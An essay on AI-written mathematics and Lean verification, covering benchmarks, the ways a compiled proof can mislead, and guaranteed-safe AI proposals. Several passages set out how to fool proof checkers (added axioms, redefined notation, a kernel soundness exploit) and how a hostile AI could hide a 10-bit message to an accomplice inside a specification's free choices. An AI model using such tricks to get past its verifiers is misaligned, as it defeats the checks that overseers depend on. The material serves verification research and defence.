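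AI systems that work in prose have solved more important Erdős problems than systems that work in formal languages. Bloom singles out three AI solutions, to problems 90, 146 and 183, as answers to famous questions on which mathematicians had written many papers. None of the three is among the seven that AlphaProof Nexus solved. Other prose results look less impressive. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, for instance, credits the model with ten Erdős problems for which it found solutions already in print.

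Solutions written in prose also need to be formalized afterward. In December 2025 DeepMind reported that its system Aletheia, which writes its proofs in prose, had solved four Erdős problems on its own. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes the formalization of one of these solutions about six months later, in 8,513 lines of Lean. Harmonic's Aristotle had failed to formalize the same paper after tens of hours.

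Newer general models have beaten the result on integer sequences. Adamczewski gave ordinary language models the same 492 conjectures, a text editor and a command line with Lean installed.

| System | Spending limit per conjecture | Conjectures tried | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | Not stated | 492 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $50 | 492 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 492 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 492 | 30% |
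| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $200 | Random 100 | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $200 | Random 100 | 44% |

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at the same price of about $10 each. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the Gemini model inside DeepMind's agent, so some of the gain comes from the models and some, perhaps, from the simpler setup. *h1* (2026) separates the two effects by running a simpler prover on the same Gemini model. The simpler prover did not always do better. All 16 of its attempts at Erdős problem 125, which AlphaProof Nexus had solved, ended when Lean timed out.

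These conjectures are mostly obscure. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for nearly half, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence lists no references. The rates are much lower on harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult, and gave five models $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

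They warn that scores like these may substantially underestimate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to formalize a standard theorem that the argument needs but Mathlib lacks. The figure of two in 68 may also be out of date. A month later OpenAI's unreleased model produced solutions to hundreds of open problems, although nobody had selected those problems for difficulty in the same way.

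### Tests of translation alone

Some benchmarks test only whether a model can turn known mathematics into Lean. They differ in what the model receives and how much it has to write.

| Test | The model receives | The model writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoformBench | Prose proof, Lean statement | Lean proof and missing definitions | 82% |
| LoCoBench | Prose theorem and proof | Lean statement and proof | 79.8% |
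| FormalTCS, translation | Prose theorem | Lean statement | 11.2% |
| FormalTCS, proving | Lean statement | Lean proof | 28.7% |

Cabannes tested nine models on AutoformBench's 341 tasks, with up to $200 per task. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, including 66 that no other model solved. It missed only one that another model solved, and no model solved the remaining 59. In Astra's solutions, 94% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas rather than the final theorem.

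The models also depended on Lean's feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of 230 single-gap tasks when it could run Lean, and 6 when it had one attempt and no tools. Even with the written argument, a model evidently needs a long process of trial and correction to translate a hard proof.

AutoformBench doesn't test for mistranslated theorems, because people wrote and audited the statements. LoCoBench, which Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AIProver*, does. They took 771 theorems with proofs from a textbook and from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and made sure none had a public Lean version. An answer counts only if the Lean code compiles, has no gaps and states exactly the original theorem.

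Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this for 41.9% of the theorems, and for 79.8% with AIProver as an added tool. AIProver alone, running on an open-weight model, did it for 36.7%.

Jana and colleagues trained AIProver with a graded reward instead of Lean's pass-or-fail verdict, which would reward a finished proof of the wrong theorem but not an unfinished proof of exactly the right one. Their scheme gives the first 0.30 and the second 0.50. They adopted it because formalizations of research mathematics often change the meaning of the original. On ShadowBench, a test they cite, the best agent's code compiled for 61.8% of the statements but kept the meaning of only 11.2%.

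*FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly low scores on one central theorem from each of 143 papers at leading theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 11.2% for translating a prose theorem into a Lean statement and 28.7% for proving a Lean statement written by experts, with eight tries at each theorem.

The 11.2% rate seems inconsistent with OpenAI's release, where 82% of the problems in the same field had full Lean proofs. One likely reason is the scoring method. Wang and colleagues accept a translation only if an automatic search can prove it equivalent to the expert's version. The two definitions of "even" mentioned earlier, 2 * b and r + r, would pass easily. For a theorem with several definitions of its own, the search may fail even when the translation is correct, so the true rate is probably higher than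 11.2%.

Chen and colleagues reported 57 to 62% on the same 143 theorems, using a different test of meaning. One of their two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had scored 8.4% in the original study. Some of the increase must come from Turing Agent's extra checking and revision, since the agent also beat ordinary coding agents on the new test, but a good deal of it probably comes from the change of test. Research statements also seem hard for everyone's methods. The pipeline in *TCSAlgBench* (2026) produced acceptable Lean statements for only 221 of 398 challenges in this field (55.5%), as judged by two AI reviewers.

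The 28.7% for proving is probably more out of date than the translation score. Three months after FormalTCS, GPT-6 Astra far outscored eight models on AutoformBench, including the two FormalTCS leaders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. There is less evidence of such rapid progress in translating statements.

Mistakes by the people and models that built the tests affect all these scores. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists common ones, such as omitting an assumption or stating a theorem only for nonnegative whole numbers when it should also cover negative ones. Such an error can make a problem trivial or impossible, so some of the 59 unsolved AutoformBench tasks might be unsolvable as written, although experts audited them.

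### One model, the same problems, prose and Lean

The lag in success rate would be clearest if one model attempted the same problems in prose and in Lean. FormalTCS comes closest to this comparison. On the same theorems, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.7 for writing a prose proof sketch and 28.7 for writing a Lean proof, an apparent lag of 40 points.

However, the two scores measure different things. The 28.7 is the percentage of theorems for which Lean accepted a complete proof. The 68.7 is an average mark from another AI model, which gives 40% of the weight to logic, 30% to completeness, 20% to correctness and 10% to clarity. A sketch with marks of 70, 60, 70 and 90 would score 28 + 18 + 14 + 9 = 69, but a referee would reject it as a proof. A model could therefore average 69 without proving any theorem in prose.

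A fair comparison would require complete proofs in both natural language and Lean, allow the same budget for each, and mark every proof right or wrong. Lean-IMO-Bench already provides the Lean half for olympiad problems, and *LEAP* (2026) credits four people with writing the benchmark's formal statements. But olympiad problems are now too easy to show a difference.

Tests on research problems would show more. The 68 Erdős conjectures have carefully reviewed Lean statements, and First Proof has a working system for grading prose proofs. The two could be combined using existing methods, but experts would have to grade the prose proofs from every new model, which is probably why such tests are rare.

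### Measuring what remains unchecked

Coverage is easier to measure than success rates, and a random sample would be enough. Mathematicians who read Lean could choose 100 of OpenAI's 722 papers at random and record whether each main theorem has a Lean proof, whether the formal statement matches the paper, and whether the argument relies on other papers that nobody has checked. If true coverage were 35%, the sample estimate would usually be within about nine percentage points of it. Repeating this every few months would show whether the backlog was shrinking.

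The sample would not show why papers lack a Lean proof. To find out, someone could have a fixed agent try to formalize a random selection of the unformalized papers on a fixed budget. If the agent finished most of them, the gap would be a matter of priorities, and a low coverage figure would not refute the catch-up view. If it failed on most, the result would support the prose-first view, unless the failures came from errors in the papers.

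OpenAI's release is only one source, and the company chose which results to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a complaint by Terence Tao about AI mathematics in general: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried. Estimating how much of all AI mathematics has been checked by machine would require the same disclosure from other laboratories and a public list of AI-written proofs that includes those without Lean code.

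## What a machine-checked proof guarantees, and what still needs a person

A Lean file can compile and still fail to support the paper that comes with it, so a tally of machine-checked papers can include checks of unequal quality. In a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard suggests asking four questions about a Lean project, especially an AI-written one: whether the Lean statement matches the paper's claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Software can now answer most of the last three, but the first still needs someone who can read Lean. Buzzard adds that for many of OpenAI's 722 papers nobody has answered all four yet, though he has no reason to expect problems.

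### Does the statement match the claim?

Buzzard's first example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Slightly adapted, it is:

```lean
def FermatWrong : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

`Prop` marks this as the definition of a statement, which could be true or false, and the arrow means "implies". The statement is false. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition anyway, because a false statement is still a statement. A correct version adds the missing conditions:

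```lean
def FermatRight : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A mistake that makes a theorem impossible to prove would eventually surface, but one that makes it easier is more dangerous because the proof goes through and nothing looks wrong. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made such a mistake using Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

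The trick relies on Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. If a formal statement asks for primes p and q with p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n, then 3 and 3 work for every even n from 6 up. For n = 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0. All six kernel checks correctly accepted Karazoupis's proof, because it does prove the statement in the file. In a separate test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the correct sum for only one.

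A careful reader can catch mistakes like these in a minute, but the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Axiom's final theorem is only a few lines long, but it refers to the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family, and Mathlib doesn't yet define most of them. Its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them are definitions that affect what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

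He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Suppose a typo made the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, describe some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's agents could not have proved it. But a proof doesn't rule out definitions that are too loose. If a definition covered the Monster and a thousand other groups, the theorem would still be true and provable, though weaker than the one mathematicians know.

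An unproved statement lacks even this support. Someone has submitted a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, to a public collection of formal conjectures. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If one of its definitions were too loose, an agent might prove it without settling the conjecture.

There is little good data on how common mismatches are. Buzzard's 38 unmatched files from OpenAI are a poor guide, since they seem to be unfinished formalizations rather than mistranslations. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a smaller audit, in which the AI agents that write a website used Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. The agents also compared the pages with the code, found 13 statements that claimed more than the files prove, and left 20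 other discrepancies for later. The numbers are rough because the agents audited their own site, but all the overclaims were in the prose.

### Does the code compile?

Checking that a short Lean file compiles takes seconds. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling a Lean project can run other programs, and AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

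A proof that compiles today may not compile next year, because Lean keeps changing. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped compiling under Lean 4.36.0, although nobody had edited them. Both needed only small repairs, which did not change the theorems. Anyone who claims that a proof compiles should therefore name the version of Lean.

### Does it prove the theorem as stated?

A file can compile without proving its theorem. Apart from `sorry`, the simplest way to cheat is to declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof:

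```lean
axiom trust_me : FermatRight

theorem fermat : FermatRight := trust_me
```

A Lean proof of `fermat` that relies on an added axiom, `trust_me`, compiles without a warning. The command `#print axioms fermat` lists `trust_me`, whereas a legitimate proof normally lists no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A file can also redefine notation such as `≠` or `^`, so that a statement looks right but means something else.

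A tool called Comparator guards against both tricks. A person writes a short challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. The AI's proof goes in a separate solution file. According to Lean's manual, Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it runs that data through the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file. SafeVerify, also listed in Lean's package directory, Reservoir, makes a similar comparison between two compiled files.

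With Comparator, nobody has to read the solution file, however long it is, but the reader still has to trust the challenge file, the definitions it imports and the sandbox. Passing the test proves less if the same AI company writes both the challenge and the solution. For example, OpenAI's challenge file for Paper 194 states only the corollary.

The editor's check marks cannot replace such a tool. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm made Lean 4.33.1 show them beside an implausibly short fake proof of the theorem. The fake proof exploited a fault in a function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel. The developers have since fixed the function.

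### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help, that relied on a bug in the kernel. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The file contained no `sorry` and passed the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that cannot be true, and the developers posted a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains the bug.

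In Lean every expression has a type. The type of 5 is the natural numbers, and the type of a proof is the statement that it proves, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the types fit together. The bug affected definitions of roughly this kind:

```lean
structure Box (T : Type) (tag : Nat) where
  content : T

inductive Tree where
  | leaf
  | node (inside : Box Tree 5)
```

A `Box` has two parameters, the type of its contents and a number called `tag`, which the box never uses. A `Tree` is either a leaf or a node holding a box with another tree inside. Since `Tree` refers to itself through `Box`, the kernel replaces the box with a simpler helper type before checking the definition. That step dropped the unused `tag`, so the kernel never checked the value given for it. An attacker could put a malformed expression there and use it to prove `False`, from which any statement follows.

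The part of Lean that reads ordinary code checks that position, but the exploit bypassed this check by using a program to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad input without help from the rest of Lean.

Every Lean release before 4.32.2 had the bug, according to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*. This casts little doubt on older proofs, because nobody would accidentally write a definition that triggers it. Comparator did not protect against the bug because it relied on the same kernel.

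Kumar's proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language. Nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped, but that copy had a separate flaw that let it accept the malformed expression. Nanoda's developers had fixed the flaw a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's flaw.

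Independent kernels protect well against accidents. If each of two kernels had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting some faulty proof, and the faults were unrelated, both would accept it only 0.01% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply when someone, or an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted, searches for an input that both kernels wrongly accept. The Collatz file shows this is possible, though a current copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

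Daniel Selsam at OpenAI has since helped the developers search the kernel for faults with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. It found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. In Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the official kernel and nanoda both now reject the July exploit.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a single command to run them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, is written in Lean and has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, so the result could be misleading only if Claude had exploited an unknown bug in the official kernel while writing the proof. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Faults in the software that compiles and runs it are still possible, so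 there is also a version in the programming language Rust.

Size is a bigger problem. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura warns that the current way of running outside kernels won't scale that far, though it does work for some very large proofs, including the Riemann proof.

The logic behind all these kernels could in principle be inconsistent, but mathematicians have little reason to worry. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that translates between standard set theory and a logic close to Lean's. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) gives a sharper result, proved with Lorenzo Bresolin, for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Such a statement has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in standard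 set theory plus the assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist.

### Does the Lean code vouch for the written proof?

All four of Buzzard's questions are about the theorem, but a reader of the paper may also want to know whether the written argument is right. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean can't settle this, and use OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as their main example. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper contains a mistake.

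A chatbot that silently repaired a faulty proof only had to produce Lean code that the kernel would accept. Translating a whole text faithfully, including its definitions, intermediate results and reasoning, is harder.

Replacing the written argument with a different one can be harmless. In one example, a chatbot was asked to put into Lean a correct proof that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when A is a symmetric matrix. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The chatbot instead used the simpler argument that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all A's entries.

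OpenAI describes its repository as formalizing the results in its papers, but some intermediate results differ. For example, the Navier–Stokes paper bounds the solution of a simpler equation and its first m derivatives in terms of the input function F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

A rough calculation suggests that the paper's version is correct. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. Solving the equation multiplies each wave by at most a constant times |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most about |k|ᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink like 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the waves in the result shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies of size about r is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.

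The Lean proof applied a more general lemma that requires one extra derivative, which F has because it is infinitely differentiable. So the kernel never checked the paper's inequality, but the mismatch doesn't affect the theorem.

In the other example, the paper and the code bound the same pressure term in different ways. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof rearranges the calculation so that it needs only the easiest case of that theorem. An agent has good reason to do this because it has to prove any result it uses that Mathlib lacks. Such mismatches are probably common in AI formalizations of long papers.

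They matter to mathematicians who build on the paper. Someone who cites the four-derivative inequality can't rely on the Lean code for it, and should check the written proof or use the five-derivative version. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review, which seems right.

Extending Armstrong's practice of freezing key statements to every lemma in the paper would close part of the gap. Lean would then verify each lemma, though not the paper's reasoning between them, and someone would have to check all the lemma statements. A model could also write new prose from the finished Lean proof. Someone must still check that prose against the code, as Bastounis and colleagues object, but the model would at least start from a correct argument.

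### Translation and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues prove that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Their proof starts from an invented textbook passage. Its author picks a polynomial equation involving n and several other unknowns, and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

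The identity holds for every number, but r exists only if N does. Take the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. It has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no N and the passage is meaningless. A careless translation compiles anyway:

```lean
noncomputable def N : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x₁ x₂ : ℕ, x₁ + x₂ ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)

theorem identity : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
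  ring
```

Here `sInf` is the smallest number in a set, but Lean's library defines it as 0 for an empty set. So N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the kernel accepts a theorem about a number that is undefined in the text.

A faithful translator would have to notice that N does not exist. That may be easy for one equation, but no program can do it for every equation with nine or more unknowns besides n. You can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, but to confirm that a particular n qualifies as N, you have to rule out infinitely many possible solutions, and there are infinitely many values of n to consider. Because equations with nine unknowns can encode the behavior of any computer program, the researchers can prove that even a machine able to solve the halting problem would sometimes fail. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" makes the problem harder without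 limit.

The theorem is correct but has little bearing on ordinary papers, because it covers only translators that must always either produce a faithful translation or report that none exists. It doesn't apply to a translator that, when it can't tell whether N exists, can ask for a proof. Blanchet's PaperFormalizer already works much like this. The translator could also add the existence of N to the formal statement as an explicit assumption, where any reader would see it.

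The limit also applies to people, unless they can do something no program can. A referee reading the textbook passage wouldn't solve the general problem either, but would ask the author to show that N exists.

The failures that Bastounis and colleagues report from practice also have simpler causes. Meta's textbook project produced 45,000 Lean declarations, and its paper reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, who checked that book, could not find a statement without a fatal error. Another reader, Brian Nugent, found that in the algebraic geometry folder the system had succeeded exactly where Mathlib already had the result. These findings point to missing definitions and weak checking, both of which can improve, and Axiom's later formalizations suggest that they have.

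Liehr and colleagues want to know whether their own theorems are true, so they need the Lean statements to accurately express them but don't mind which proofs the agent finds. To practice reading Lean, they had a model produce two versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and tried to spot the bad one. Their approach works well for authors, who know what they meant, but other readers have to take more on trust. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

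### How much a person still has to read

The amount of reading depends much more on the definitions in a theorem than on the length of its proof.

| Theorem | Length of Lean proof | Lines to read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 1 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof, only a statement | Over 10,000 |

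For the classification, a person needs to read about one line in 7,700. At an illustrative rate of 100 lines an hour, that would take 56 hours. This is a lot of work for one reader, but very little compared with refereeing the original 15,000 pages.

Later theorems in the same field should require less reading. Once human reviewers have accepted the sporadic groups into Mathlib, people checking the next theorem about them will need to read only its own few lines. But a larger library saves reading only if someone has read it. Human experts have checked Mathlib's 2.5 million lines, but Tau Ceti, which AI wrote, already has over 3 million. If mathematicians build on unread definitions, one mistake could affect hundreds of theorems. This is partly why Avigad and colleagues fear that rushing to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

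Hales reports that Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. wants to formalize all known mathematics and asks people to imagine the next trillion lines of code. At the classification's ratio, a trillion lines would contain about 130 million lines of definitions for people to read, about 50 times the size of Mathlib today. Reusing definitions would reduce that number, but probably not enough for a few dozen reviewers to handle.

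Tests can replace some of the reading. Each sporadic group is the only simple group of its size, so a Lean proof that the group defined as M₁₁ is simple and has 7,920 elements would show that its definition is right. Axiom or anyone else could prove the same kind of fact for all 26 sporadic groups. A reviewer could then read 26 short statements instead of most of the definitions behind them.

AI can also look for mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to check particular steps in the Navier–Stokes paper, it found each discrepancy in a little over three minutes, though they had told it what to look for and still had to check its answers by hand. Meta relied mainly on AI models to check whether its textbook translations were faithful, and those checks missed errors that readers found quickly. For now, models are useful for deciding what a person should read first, but a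 person should still read the formal statement even when a model finds no mismatches.

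## Whether the skill carries over from mathematics to safety proofs

A mathematician can rely on Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after reading only its one-line statement, because the kernel checks the rest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems that people don't trust, in which a system would affect the world only through outputs that come with a guarantee of safety, ideally a formal proof. Christian Szegedy is one of its 17 authors, and the plan for building the prover follows his 2020 paper on autoformalization.

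### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guaranteed-safe AI approach has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI's output meets the specification in any situation the world model allows. If nobody can find a formal proof, the guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm.

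One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI proposes a sequence, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. Before the machine starts, the verifier has to show that the risk from the sequence stays below a set bound. Without a world model, a proof could cover only properties of the sequence itself, such as its length, and not what the molecule would do to a person.

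A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people don't need to understand the proof, or to understand or trust the AI that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognize. If a hostile AI submitted a false proof, the checker would reject it, unless the AI had found a bug in the checker, as in the false Collatz proof.

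A hostile AI could still exploit any freedom the specification leaves it. Suppose a task has 1,023 acceptable answers. The AI can give any of them or decline to answer, so it has 1,024 choices, enough to hide a 10-bit message to an accomplice. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, suggests a remedy in the reply *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If the AI also has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only answer or decline, which conveys one bit.

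### The part that faster formalization makes cheaper

A kernel checks a theorem about a power grid exactly as it checks one about prime numbers, so faster formalization directly helps with verification. In 2024 the labor of formalization looked like a serious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees were very burdensome even for simple properties of software, because they required highly specialized labor. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) likewise attributes the rarity of verified software more to the effort of writing proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory. It gives a whole lemma to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent with no special training in theorem proving, without restricting how the agent writes the proof. This worked better than the elaborate systems that earlier researchers had built for the purpose.

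The argument for transfer is that safety proofs are formal proofs. People rarely wrote them because they took too much work, and during 2026 the time needed fell from years to days.

But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the world model more accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system will behave safely with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and n at 1,000, that is about 37%, so even a flawless proof supports only a weak guarantee. Lowering ε to one in a million would raise the figure to 99.9%, but that takes better science and measurements.

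AI can help with the other two parts less directly. Models and specifications are code, so an agent can draft them, look for contradictions, and find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. Ammann expects such assistants to speed up modeling a great deal, while human experts stay in charge and can read everything. But agents became fast at mathematics largely because they could check their proofs with the kernel, and no program can check whether a definition of harm is right.

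### Dickson's critique and the replies

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Neither is true of a statement that an AI will do no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They also warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimizes for it. A rough measure of harm might be accurate in ordinary use but become inaccurate when a capable AI searches for outputs that score as harmless.

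Andrew Dickson made the fullest case against the approach in 2024, in one of the two critiques that Ammann mainly answers. He accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving. His main objection is that proofs are about symbols, not physical systems. Engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander for design errors, but this could not guarantee a successful landing, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

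Dickson also thinks that the threats safety researchers care about most are too complex to model. He says that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. He doesn't expect AI to help much with this modeling until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Even a valid proof about a DNA machine would not show that a particular physical machine matches the one the proof describes.

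Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a part's temperature is enough to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees won't overheat. Engineers can also monitor the running system and switch to a cautious backup when observations depart from the model.

She applies the same idea to viruses. Instead of simulating a body, researchers could check whether any protein that a DNA sequence encodes could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells to let a virus in. A sequence could fail the check without being dangerous, and a rule against such sequences would block some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits that this is too hard for current science. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which Ammann also answers, that such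 proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, offers an easier version in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse to make anything else. The theorem would then be about a machine that compares a sequence with a list, which engineers can state precisely. The board would decide what is dangerous, and nobody could make a new sequence until the board approved it. Safety would depend much less on the proof, but people could plausibly write it.

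To check that the proof matches the machine, Ammann proposes combining tamper-resistant hardware with cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. She acknowledges that someone would still need to trust the hardware.

The biggest concession is Ammann's view that the approach doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and critical software. Hatfield-Dodds, who was offered co-authorship, complains that advocates discuss such closed domains when defending the plan's feasibility, but powerful general AI when explaining why the world needs it. He also calls the plan "vaporware", which another commenter found unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and funders were already paying for test projects.

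Dickson seems right about general-purpose AI, where nobody has come close to writing the specification. Ammann and Omohundro have the stronger argument where a short rule, such as a list or a limit, captures most of what people want. Software is somewhere between these cases and has by far the most evidence.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

A program is already a formal object, so its world model needs only assumptions about its inputs and, for security, about what an attacker can do. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a test of AI-written verified code, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof. Software therefore shows how well AI can write specifications and proofs when it has to model little of the physical world.

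Suppose you want a routine that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification requires the output to be in increasing order:

```lean
def SortSpec (sort : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def lazySort (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem lazySort_ok : SortSpec lazySort := by
  intro xs
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

A function from lists to lists meets `SortSpec` if, for every input, each number in the output is no larger than any number after it. `lazySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so Lean accepts the proof that `lazySort` meets the specification.

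The specification omits any link between output and input. Adding one is harder than it looks, because several natural conditions still admit a useless program. Here are some attempts, each keeping the conditions above it:

| Condition added | Useless program that still passes | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Output is in order | Return an empty list | [] |
| Output is as long as the input | Return a list of zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
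| Output contains the same values as the input | Keep one copy of each value and fill up with the smallest | [1, 1, 3] |
| Output is a rearrangement of the input | None | The correct answer is [1, 3, 3] |

In Lean, the last condition is `(sort xs).Perm xs`. It makes the other conditions redundant except the first, which requires the output to be in order. A program that meets the first and last conditions sorts correctly.

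A sorting program can satisfy its full specification and still be too slow to use, because the specification does not limit running time. For example, a program could try every ordering of its input until it finds a sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years.

People find the missing condition quickly because they already know what sorting is. An AI could help by comparing the first and last specifications and finding an input, such as [3, 1, 3], on which they differ. But somebody has to recognize that the empty list is the wrong answer. A safety specification can fail in the same way. A DNA machine that never makes anything satisfies a rule that only forbids harm, so engineers also have to specify what the machine is for.

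### Writing the proof and writing the specification

Most tests of AI-written verified software give the model the specification. Of the eight tests that *P³* (2026) compares, only VERINA and CLEVER also ask the model to write it. *VERINA* (2025) lets researchers score code, specification and proof separately.

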